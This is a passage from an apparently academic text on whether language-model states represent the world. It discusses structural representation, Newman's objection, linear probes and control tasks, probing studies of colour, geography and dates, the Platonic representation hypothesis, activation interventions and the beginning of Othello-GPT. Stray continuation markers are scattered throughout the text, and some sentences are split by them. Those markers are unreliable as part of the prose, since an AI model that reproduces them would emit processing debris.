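| u₂, u₄ | 0.6 | feeder, pond | Yes |
| u₃, u₄ | 0.1 | nest, pond | No |
| u₁, u₂ | 0.1 | gate, feeder | No |
| u₂, u₃ | 0.0 | feeder, nest | No |

Every strongly correlated pair maps to neighbours and no other pair does, so f preserves adjacency. Of the 24 ways to pair four units with four places, only one other does this, and it reverses the row, so that u₃ goes with the feeder and u₂ with the nest. The correlations alone don't determine which of the two is right, but for place cells we can find out by checking where the animal is when each cell fires.

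This f is an isomorphism, meaning it pairs units and places one to one with none left over. A homomorphism is less demanding, because it may map several items to the same one and relations need to carry over in only one direction. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, explains why a homomorphism is often the better notion. A thermometer whose liquid rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in one-centimetre steps has 101 possible heights but far more temperatures to represent, so no isomorphism exists. There is still a homomorphism, because a higher temperature never produces a lower column, and the thermometer has a resolution of one degree.

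### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that saying two things share a structure means little by itself. Bertrand Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world that causes our perceptions. Newman objected that if we can choose the relations freely, any collection with the right number of members has any structure we like.

To see this with the four units, ignore their correlations and pair them with the places in numerical order, so that u₁ goes with the nest, u₂ with the gate, u₃ with the pond and u₄ with the feeder. Then define a new relation R by copying the answer from the world:

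R(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

R holds between u₁ and u₂, u₂ and u₃, and u₃ and u₄, and between no other pair. It preserves adjacency perfectly because we defined it to do so. We could define such a relation on four spoons in a drawer. Four items form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of neighbours among four places, and we could define a relation on the same units to match any of them.

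An obvious response is to exclude invented relations. Maley gives a similar example in which 0 °C is paired with a height of 12 centimetres, 1 °C with 44 and 2 °C with 5, and someone invents an ordering of heights to fit. He instead requires the mapping to preserve the natural order of magnitudes, so that lower temperatures are paired with lower heights.

This blocks Newman's construction but still leaves too many matches. Any magnitude in which the four units differ, such as size, orders them, and that ordering has the same structure as the order of places along the track. Larger structures are harder to match by accident, but a brain or a network also has many relations to choose from. Maley doesn't claim that a natural correspondence is enough for representation. The Nikola Tesla statue in his office probably warms and cools with the air, but he doesn't think it represents the temperature.

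### From resemblance to use

Later philosophers kept Craik's idea of a model in the head and tried to say what it needs besides a match.

In a 1996 book, Robert Cummins distinguished a representation's content from its target. The content depends on the representation's structure, and the target is whatever the system is using the representation to deal with. An error is a mismatch between the two. On this account, the tide predictor with the wrong setting for the Moon is in error because its target is Bristol. That is plausible, but something has to make Bristol the target. For a mechanism in the brain, Cummins explained the target by the mechanism's function, which brings back the questions about selection and learning.

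In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie emphasised that a representation can resemble what it represents purely in its relations. A paint sample has the same colour as the paint, but cells that represent places don't have to be laid out like those places, because the strength of the connections between cells can correspond to the distance between places. They also required that a representation be interpreted, which they understood in terms of how the vehicle affects the system's behaviour towards what it represents.

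William Ramsey (2007) asked what a state does that justifies calling it a representation and not just a cause. He thought detectors fail this challenge, since a frog's cell that fires at flies and triggers the tongue could be just a switch. A map does better because the system uses it as a stand-in for the territory. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) argued that the map's resemblance to the territory must itself help cause the system's success, so that a more accurate map makes success more likely.

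Shea requires that the relation between vehicles affect later processing or behaviour, and he uses his theory of task functions to define success. He also thinks that the relation itself has content. In the rat, the link between u₁ and u₃ would represent that the gate is next to the nest. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* questions whether the relation needs content and mentions a looser definition by Gallistel, on which the relation has to match but doesn't have to mean anything.

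The usual reply to Newman combines these ideas by requiring that a system exploit a correspondence for it to ground content. Suppose that units with correlated activity excite each other, and that the rat plans its route by letting activity spread from the unit for its present position until it reaches u₂. When the rat starts at the nest, activity passes from u₃ to u₁, u₄ and then u₂, and the rat goes past the gate and the pond to the feeder. If an experimenter strengthened the connection between u₃ and u₂, activity would pass directly between them, and the rat would look for a direct passage that isn't there. The rat's success therefore depends on how well these connections match the track, and not on R or the units' sizes, which don't affect its route planning. Use also determines which end of the row stands for the nest and which for the feeder, since the rat starts at the nest and finds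 food at the other end.

### How much use is enough?

Artiga applies the same kind of test to simpler animals. Some crickets have hearing cells that respond to the ultrasonic calls of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell has only two states, on and off, and fires 50 times faster when on. Critics can easily find a relation between silence and ultrasound that corresponds to this difference in firing rate, so they say that even a simple detector is a structural representation. But if a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster when on, and it still switched on at the right moments, the cricket would escape as often as before. The cricket therefore uses the cell's two states but not the relation between them.

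The test also casts doubt on whether the layout of the primary visual cortex is a structural representation. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and Maley regards this as a standard example. One explanation of the layout is that it saves wiring. Artiga argues that if that is all it does, moving the cells without changing their connections would not affect how well the animal sees, so the animal isn't exploiting the layout. The cells might still represent edges, but for some reason other than their location.

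Some very simple mechanisms meet the conditions these theories set. Bees that learn to connect yellow with nectar do well because yellow flowers continue to provide it. Artiga imagines a child painting all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees that learn to connect pink with nectar will forage badly once the paint has gone, because their learned connection doesn't match a lasting one in the world. So the bees exploit a relation between two internal states, though few people would say they have a map.

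One could also require that part of the system respond to the relation, perform several mathematical operations on the vehicles, or use them when the thing they represent is absent. Artiga worries that these conditions, rather than shared structure, would then explain why a mechanism counts as a representation. This is a good objection to the claim that shared structure alone makes some mechanisms clear cases of representation, but it is weaker against the claim that structure helps determine content, which Artiga leaves aside.

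Structure also may not supply any information that a list couldn't. Artiga and Martínez (2025) report in *Editors' introduction* that Stephen Mann has shown that a set of vehicles can carry more information when their arrangement counts, but that some unstructured set could always carry the same amount. He suggests looking for the difference in how hard a problem is to compute with each kind of set. For example, a rat could store a separate route for each of the 12 ordered pairs of places on the track. With 100 places it would need 9,900 routes, whereas a map of which places are next to each other would let it work out each route when needed.

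### Williams's two tests

Williams divides exploitation into two questions that researchers can ask about a language model:

- Causal sensitivity: does the relation among internal states make a difference to later processing?
- Success relevance: does the system's success depend on how well that relation matches the relation in the world?

He illustrates causal sensitivity with an example from Shea. Neurons might differ in colour, and by chance their shades might correspond to something in a person's surroundings. No process in the brain takes these shades as input, so they don't represent anything. To explain success relevance, he imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between the patterns, the asteroids don't help explain why the frog catches flies.

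Causal sensitivity in this sense concerns relations between vectors, so an effect of a single activation vector on the output is not yet evidence of it. Williams discusses experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues in which adding a certain vector often changed a model's answer from a country to its capital. To establish that the model uses a relation, researchers would have to show, for instance, that it computes the difference between its vectors for "France" and "Paris" and applies that difference to "Poland". Williams presents this as a speculative extension of the results. Even if researchers showed that the model does this, they would have to test separately whether it uses other relations, such as distance.

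### Maley and Mallory on analogue representation

In 2026 Maley and Fintan Mallory disagreed about whether a representation counts as structural only if a system uses its structure. Maley argues that "analogue" and "structural" are two names for one kind of representation. In a thermometer, a taller column of liquid represents a higher temperature. In a black-and-white photograph, the shade of grey at each point represents the amount of light, and the positions of the points preserve positions in the scene. A weather map could combine readings from many thermometers. Maley concludes that thermometers, photographs and maps differ only in which dimensions they preserve and how many.

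In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory gives up his earlier preference for isomorphism, which forbids two vehicles from having the same content, since there is no good reason for that restriction. He still distinguishes analogue from structural representation. A set of vehicles is analogue if its structure mirrors something in the world, and it becomes structural only when the system uses relations between the vehicles to compute relations between the things they represent. A medium can have any number of dimensions that the system has no operations to respond to.

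Maley prefers to separate a representation from the computations performed on it, partly because a photograph is not a mechanism and performs no computations. Both positions are reasonable, and the dispute is largely about how to classify representations. Maley agrees that for brains and language models we need independent reasons, including a state's effects on later processing, to say that the state represents anything. But Mallory's terms are more convenient for networks because they distinguish patterns that researchers can find from patterns that the network uses.

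His most interesting claim is that attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between tokens, makes relations between vectors usable. To revise the vector for one token, an attention head computes a query vector q from it and a key vector k from each token it can draw on. It then multiplies them to get a score:

q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ

In the earlier sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", suppose the query for "it" is (2, 1), the key for "class" is (1, 1) and the key for "student" is (1, −1). The scores are 3 for "class" and 1 for "student". If we ignore the other tokens and a scaling factor, the head turns these scores into weights of e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12, so "it" receives information mostly from "class". The relation between the query and key vectors therefore affects later processing, as causal sensitivity requires.

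Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and compresses it into a single vector. He says such a network has no operation for computing relations between word vectors. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because a recurrent language model normally chooses its next word by multiplying its current vector by a stored vector for each word. Attention compares only tokens in the current passage, so it doesn't automatically make a whole map of cities available to the model. If a question mentions Poland but not Prague, for example, there is no vector for "Prague" to compare.

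### A match with the world or with text

Success relevance is harder to establish for a text-bound system, because the way people write about things also depends on how those things are related. People presumably mention Warsaw together with Kraków more often than with Lima. A network that learned only which words occur together would therefore arrange its vectors somewhat as the cities are arranged. Let T be a relation among words in the training text, f a mapping from vectors to words, and g a mapping from words to places. If both mappings preserve relations, then

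V(a, b) if and only if T(f(a), f(b)) if and only if H(g(f(a)), g(f(b)))

The vectors match the world because they match the text and the text matches the world. Williams points out that the network might be using only the match with the text, which would make the match with the world a by-product.

There is good evidence that patterns in text could give a model's representations the same structure as the things its words refer to. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that circular arrangements of months and map-like arrangements of places can arise because words for nearby times or places occur together more often. It proves this for simple models that give each word one fixed vector and finds that the predictions also hold for larger models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that fixed word vectors reproduce much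 of what researchers had taken as evidence that language models represent place and time. Language models often do better, but where the study could examine their advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. More detailed information about which words occur together would produce the same pattern, since places in one country share a language and institutions, and their names therefore tend to appear with similar words.

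A model's vectors contain information about the world, but a printed atlas does too, so containing such information does not establish grounding. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) is therefore too quick to conclude from patterns of this kind that the vectors contain "grounded information about the real world".

A similar problem arises for animals. A rat's place cells match patterns in its sensory input as well as places, just as the frog's cell matches a pattern on the retina as well as a fly. But a rat that tracks the patterns and misses the food will starve, which is a reason to think its cells are about places. For a model that takes in and produces only text, it is less clear why a representation would be about the city rather than the word.

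Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models are models of the corpus they were trained on. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Klein accepts that they can also represent causal structures in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein take a more favourable view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including structural ones.

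Williams thinks the question is open even for a model that has only learned to predict text, because knowing how things really are can help it predict. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, for example, the model might start from the real capitals and then alter them to fit the narrator. But it might also go directly from "France" to "Paris" using patterns in the text, without any structure whose role is to match the world.

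Williams proposes deciding between these possibilities by adjusting a layer's vectors to match either real geography or word statistics more closely, then comparing how the changes affect the model's success. Success may mean producing likely continuations or giving true answers, depending on how the model was trained. The test also requires the two structures to differ somewhere. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja".

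The proposal is sensible, but a positive result would rule out only the word statistics that the experimenters compared with geography. Simple co-occurrence may favour Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the words that usually follow "The capital of Australia is" favour Canberra. With more elaborate statistics, the structure of the text matches that of the world wherever the texts are accurate. The two structures differ most clearly where the texts are wrong or omit something, such as the distance between two villages that no text mentions together. If a network worked out that distance from its relations among other places, it would be hard to explain its success without mentioning where the villages are.

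## Measuring what a network's states correspond to

Researchers have two main ways to compare the structure of a network's activation vectors with the structure of the world. They can fit a probe that predicts some property of the world from the vectors, or they can check whether similar things produce vectors that lie close together. Both methods have given impressive results for language models trained only on text, but these results are easy to over-interpret.

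### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a layer of a language model carries information about where cities are. We give the model the name of each city, record the layer's activation vector h, and look up the city's longitude y in an atlas. Using some of the cities, we then search for weights W and a constant b that make this equation as nearly true as possible:

y = Wh + b

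The language model stays as it was, and we adjust only W and b.

Imagine a layer with just two units. It produces the vectors (−1, 1) for Lisbon, (0.4, 0.4) for Paris and (2, 1) for Warsaw, whose longitudes are about −9, 2 and 21 degrees. One equation fits all three cities exactly:

longitude = 10h₁ + 5h₂ − 4

This proves nothing, because three adjustable numbers could have fitted these vectors to any three longitudes, including random ones. The real test is on cities that we kept out of the fitting. If the vector for Prague is (1.5, 0.8), the probe predicts 15 degrees, and the true value is 14. Suppose it also predicts −2 for Madrid (really −4) and 18 for Budapest (really 19). The usual score, R², compares the squared errors with how widely the true values spread around their mean:

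R² = 1 − (1² + 2² + 1²) / 293 ≈ 0.98

A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the average longitude for every city scores 0.

Real layers have thousands of units, so researchers often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. They also prefer simple probes, because if a linear probe can read some information from a layer, the more complex layers that follow could read it too. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. But one failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, just as a child giving up is weak evidence that an adult would fail.

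Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites a point that Tiago Pimentel and colleagues made in 2020, that an activation vector can't carry more information about a property than the network's input does. For anyone with an atlas, the name "Warsaw" already determines the longitude, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network added any information. But the network can put the information into a form that is easy to read, which is what a linear probe detects.

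### When the probe learns the answer itself

Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it may simply learn the answer for each word and use the activation vector only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They worked with ELMo, an early network that produces vectors for words in context, and with probes that predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word.

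For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
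|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the second is nearly as accurate on nonsense tags, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it made the word easier to identify.

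Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which got 74.5 percent of the random tags right. That made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if it can identify the word from its vector, so the score also depends partly on the vectors.

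Control tasks also guard only against memorisation by the probe. They work because the same words turn up in training and testing. If each city appears only once, memorising the longitudes of some cities doesn't help with the others, so a probe trained on random longitudes would fail the test. A probe trained on the real longitudes might still have learned some other property that correlates with longitude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity to show that the network genuinely encodes the property being tested.

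Yetman gives the example of Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original data. Yetman replies that indirect information is still information, since cells in the visual cortex carry information about objects through patterns on the retina. This is a fair defence of probing, but for grounding it matters a great deal which of two correlated properties a state is about.

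### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether the way language models arrange colour words matches the way people see colours. They used CIELAB, a system that gives every colour coordinates for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, so that the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They located the colour words in this system using a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples.

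The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all early systems trained on text. The researchers put each colour word into the same sentences about objects such as skirts and fans, averaged the resulting vectors, and compared the models with CIELAB in two ways.

The first needs no probe. The 18 most common colour words form 153 pairs, which one can rank by how similar their vectors are and again by how similar the colours look, as measured in CIELAB. Kendall's τ, which measures the agreement between the two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored about 0.24. This means that the rankings put two randomly chosen pairs in the same order about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

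The second method was a linear probe that connected the vectors with CIELAB coordinates. For the control task, Abdou and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the colour samples. The models' best selectivity, measured as a difference in explained variance, was between 0.74 and 0.78.

The language models did only slightly better than the baselines. Fixed word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, had a τ of 0.23 and a selectivity of 0.72. Counts of which words occur near each other had a selectivity of 0.70 to 0.72. So simple statistics of the text were enough to produce most of the resemblance. Williams, discussing the study in 2025, calls the correspondences modest.

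Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, while those that describe many different things matched it better. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones, perhaps because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured, which leads people to communicate about warm colours more efficiently. These differences fit the idea that people's perception of colour shapes how they write, and that a model can recover some of the structure of that perception from their writing. Abdou and colleagues also tried two models trained on images or video as well as text, and found no major difference.

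### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released that year. They compiled three lists of places and three of people, works and news headlines, and gave every name or headline to the models. They then trained linear probes on the models' activation vectors to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. Only the probes learned from the coordinates and dates; the experiment didn't change the language models, which were already trained.

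For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the linear probes achieved these scores on held-out items:

| List | Items | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.75 |

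Probe scores rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Probes with a hidden layer were hardly more accurate than linear ones. Adding a question about the place's location to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the map might come from the probe. Suppose the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country and no information about where the countries are. The probe could weight each feature by that country's average latitude:

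latitude ≈ 52 × (in Poland) + 47 × (in France) + …

A probe could produce a rough map, with every Polish city in the middle of Poland, even if the model encoded only which country each city is in. The probe would have learned the countries' positions from the atlas coordinates used to train it.

To test this, the researchers left one country out of the probes' training data, then used the probes to predict the locations of places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the proportion of all places whose predicted positions were closer to the correct spot than the place's own prediction, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures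 raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models have learned more than country or century membership, but they admitted that a hierarchy of regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

*World Properties without World Models* repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors on the original lists of world places and historical figures. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2 did much better, but within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. Word vectors did worse partly because they can't distinguish two towns with the same name. Vectors for particular Wikipedia articles, still without any processing of context, matched the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

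This is a strong criticism of the claim that the world map shows more than word associations. But it is incomplete, because the study left out the places in the United States, where Llama-2 scored 0.86 and national borders could not have contributed. Sorting places by state could explain some of that score. The original score was poor for New York City, where a detailed map would be most useful.

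*World Properties without World Models* also tested claims about inner states. Other researchers had decoded emotions from a model's activations using stories that never name the emotion, partly to ensure that the probe wasn't detecting the word itself. In the paper's test with similar stories, fixed word vectors could separate twelve emotions quite well. Even without the word "grief", a story about grief still shares other associated words with stories on the same subject.

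Garg proposes reading any probe score against a floor, meaning what some simpler input already predicts, and a ceiling, meaning the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, we could take the fixed vectors' best score for places, 0.59, as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. The largest Llama-2 model then recovered about (0.91 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.78 of the range between them. Garg used a simpler floor, the spelling of the names. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling alone gave half to two-thirds of the raw R², perhaps because spelling can hint at location, as it does in Polish place names. The New York result was inconclusive. The right floor depends on what one wants to rule out, and a floor based on spelling doesn't rule out word associations.

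A linear probe tests for a single direction along which, say, the years increase. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extended the original study by looking instead for curves and curved surfaces in the smallest Llama-2 model. It used the same lists of works and American places, and found such shapes for both time and space. A curve can keep neighbouring years together without placing 1950 and 2020 at opposite ends of a straight line. If content depends on shared structure, this difference matters because it affects which relations the network can use.

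Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied objects described in made-up texts instead of famous places, and report that probes could recover the objects' positions. The invented arrangements do not appear in the training data, so this result is harder to explain by the objects' names usually occurring together. The texts still state the positions, though, and a probe might benefit from words such as "above" and "left".

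### Comparisons with people

If text reflects how people perceive things, language models may recover some parts of human concepts from it. To find out which parts, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same rating tasks that people had completed for about 4,400 words. The tasks covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, and how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands and feet. The models' ratings resembled people's most on the properties unrelated to perception or movement, less on the sensory ones, and very little on those related to movement.

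Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties, which suggests that text leaves out something that pictures supply. But the models also differed in other ways, including size and training data. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results when they asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other stimuli were. The answers recovered the colour wheel from text alone, and GPT-4's training on images gave it no particular advantage for visual stimuli.

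Both studies measured models' answers, not their activation vectors. A model might answer questions about movement badly even if some internal state carried the information, or answer them well by repeating what people say about an object. The results are therefore better evidence of what people put into words than of what any state represents.

People born blind provide a different test of what language can teach, since they can't have learned about colour by seeing it. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies which found that such people can acquire coherent knowledge of colours, something John Locke and David Hume thought impossible. In one, Armin Saysani and colleagues (2018) asked blind and sighted people how similar colours are. People who had never seen a colour gave judgements strikingly similar to those of sighted people.

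Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups understood equally well why things have the colours they do. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations.

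In an earlier study of animals by Kim and colleagues (2019), blind participants seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about the animals' size, shape and texture, and least about colour. This counts against the idea that blind people learn how things look by remembering what others tell them, because sighted people found colour easiest to describe.

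So language, together with other experience, can teach a person a good deal about the structure of colour. A language model reaches some of the same results, but probably in a different way, since it is good at facts that blind people often miss. The comparison also isn't between learning from text and learning from vision, because a blind person can hold a tomato while someone calls it red, or feel the sun on a dark coat, and she already has many thoughts about the things that have colours.

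People born blind show that someone can think about a colour without having seen it. When a person born blind says that ripe tomatoes are red, few people would deny that she is talking about red. So a language model's lack of vision doesn't by itself show that its states aren't about colour, but her case gives no reason to think that text alone is enough for them to be about colour.

### Do different networks converge?

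A resemblance to human concepts might come from training on human writing. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious claim, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that a common reality produces both images and text, and that models' internal representations should converge on the statistical structure of that reality as the models improve, whatever data they learn from.

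To test this, Huh and colleagues took pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item i, they found the k items with the most similar vectors in each model, and then measured how much these two sets of neighbours, Vᵢ and Lᵢ, overlapped across all N items:

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

Suppose k is 3 and the nearest neighbours of a harbour picture in the vision model are pictures of a ship, a beach and a bridge. If the nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model are the captions for the ship, the beach and a storm, the overlap for this item is 2/3. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. However, the highest scores were only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counted as strong agreement.

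One advantage of this evidence over a probe is that a vision model trained only on pictures has no word statistics to copy. Its agreement with the language model must therefore come from something that pictures and captions share, and the obvious candidate is the things in the pictures. But captions describe those things, so the language model could match the pictures by matching the captions.

Several studies from 2026 have since narrowed the claim. Larger networks can look more similar by chance, and searching through many layers for the best match raises the scores further. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the trend then disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement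 of items at once, but it remained for measures based on neighbours. Models' representations are becoming more similar in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are.

Some similarity between networks exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.61 between trained language models, but 0.86 between the same kind of networks with random weights. Networks with a common design apparently process inputs in similar ways whatever their weights. The measure compares whole arrangements, so this finding doesn't explain why a vision model and a language model would represent the same items as neighbours.

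Critics also disagree about whether the trend continues. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that newer and stronger language models hardly come any closer to vision models. For a picture of a car, a vision model's nearest match may be another car seen from the same angle, while a language model's nearest match for the caption is one about the same model of car, seen from any angle. Better captions didn't close the gap. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative enough, but they also find that a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind. The most defensible version of the hypothesis is thus the fairly weak claim that models trained on different data come to agree about what is similar to what, within the limits of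 what each kind of data contains.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides more impressive evidence by comparing how vectors affect a network's output. For each word, it identifies the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly have the same arrangement in language and vision models, apart from a rotation. Researchers could take a word's vector from a text-only model, rotate it, and add it to the representation of one image region in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then reported a different object in that region. Since the vector came from a model that had never processed an image, the resemblance is hard to attribute to chance.

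Landau and Keren object that no amount of similarity between models can show what the models represent. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. The data also fit the more modest claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Two networks' representations might be similar because both networks learned what people choose to photograph and write about. Even if the similarity is due to the objects themselves, it doesn't provide a standard by which either set of vectors could be wrong.

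### Location, climate or words about climate

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. They therefore looked for individual units in Llama-2 whose weights resembled those of their probes, and found some whose activity varied with the locations of places or the dates of works. They switched off a few of these units and recorded where the model's predictions worsened most.

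One unit tracked the locations of places but may not represent location. The ten predictions that worsened most without it were all in sentences about climate, and several came just before the code geographers use for a tropical climate. Climate depends partly on latitude, so a probe could predict latitude quite well from a unit that the model uses only for climate. The unit might also represent neither climate nor location, and only help the model choose words that writers often use for hot, wet places. For another unit that tracked location, many of the predictions that worsened most were in sentences about Europe, such as one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there.

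Probes and similarity scores can show that a network's states carry information about the world and that the arrangement of those states resembles the world's structure. They can't show whether the network uses that information or arrangement, or whether the states are about the world or about the text.

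## Changing a network's states to see whether it uses them

When Gurnee and Tegmark switched off a unit that tracked location, the network got worse at predicting words about climate. The network therefore used the unit, but switching a unit off reveals little about what the network uses it for. An experimenter can learn more by giving a state a specific new value. If a state represents Warsaw's location, and the experimenter changes it to place Warsaw where Paris is, the network should answer the same question as though Warsaw were in France.

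Observing the network can't replace such an intervention. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that use is a causal notion, and that two things can go together because a third causes both. It describes a 1998 experiment with images of a transparent cylinder that seems to rotate first one way and then the other. Activity in area MT, a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion, predicted which direction observers reported. The image was ambiguous, so it doesn't explain the match, but some other process could have driven both the activity and the reports.

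### Adding a vector or copying a state

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of some vector v to the activation vector h while the network is processing an input:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the size of the change. Take the imaginary layer with two units again, whose probe read longitude as 10h₁ + 5h₂ − 4 and gave 21 degrees for Warsaw's vector, (2, 1). We ask the network whether Warsaw is east of Berlin, and before it finishes we add 1.9 times the vector (−1, 0):

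h′ = (2, 1) + 1.9 × (−1, 0) = (0.1, 1)

The probe now reads 2 degrees, the longitude of Paris. We chose the vector to change the probe's reading, so the new reading is not evidence about the network. To get that evidence, we check whether the network now answers "no".

Adding (0, −3.8) instead gives (2, −2.8), for which the probe's output is also 2 degrees. If the later layers take longitude only from the first unit, only the first edit changes the network's answer. An intervention can therefore fail even when the network uses longitude, because the edit changed the wrong part of the vector. Edits can also produce vectors that the network would never compute on its own, and its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

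The other common method avoids this last problem by copying a state from another input. We ask whether Paris is east of Berlin and save the vector for Paris. Then we ask whether Warsaw is east of Berlin, and replace the vector for Warsaw with the saved one. If the answer changes to "no", the copied vector caused the change. However, that vector presumably also carried the word "Paris", and the network might have used that. Researchers therefore try to copy only the part of the vector that they think carries the content.

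Experiments that change a network's states also need a control, because almost any disturbance changes the output somehow. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets out a strict control for the claim that when a model explains its own answer to a multiple-choice question, the explanation depends on which cue was in the prompt. To support this claim, an experimenter must replace the state for one cue with the state for another and show that the explanation shifts towards what it would have been with the second cue. The shift must also be larger than the effect of an intervention built in the same way that carries no information about either cue. If both interventions have the same effect, the experimenter has only found a part of the network that matters for producing explanations.

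### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, and every move changes some of them.

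Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict moves in Othello. They wanted to know whether a network that learns only from sequences can do more than memorise correlations among symbols. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill was its own token, and each game was a sequence of these tokens. The network began with random weights, and its training data did not include the rules or state that the squares form a grid.

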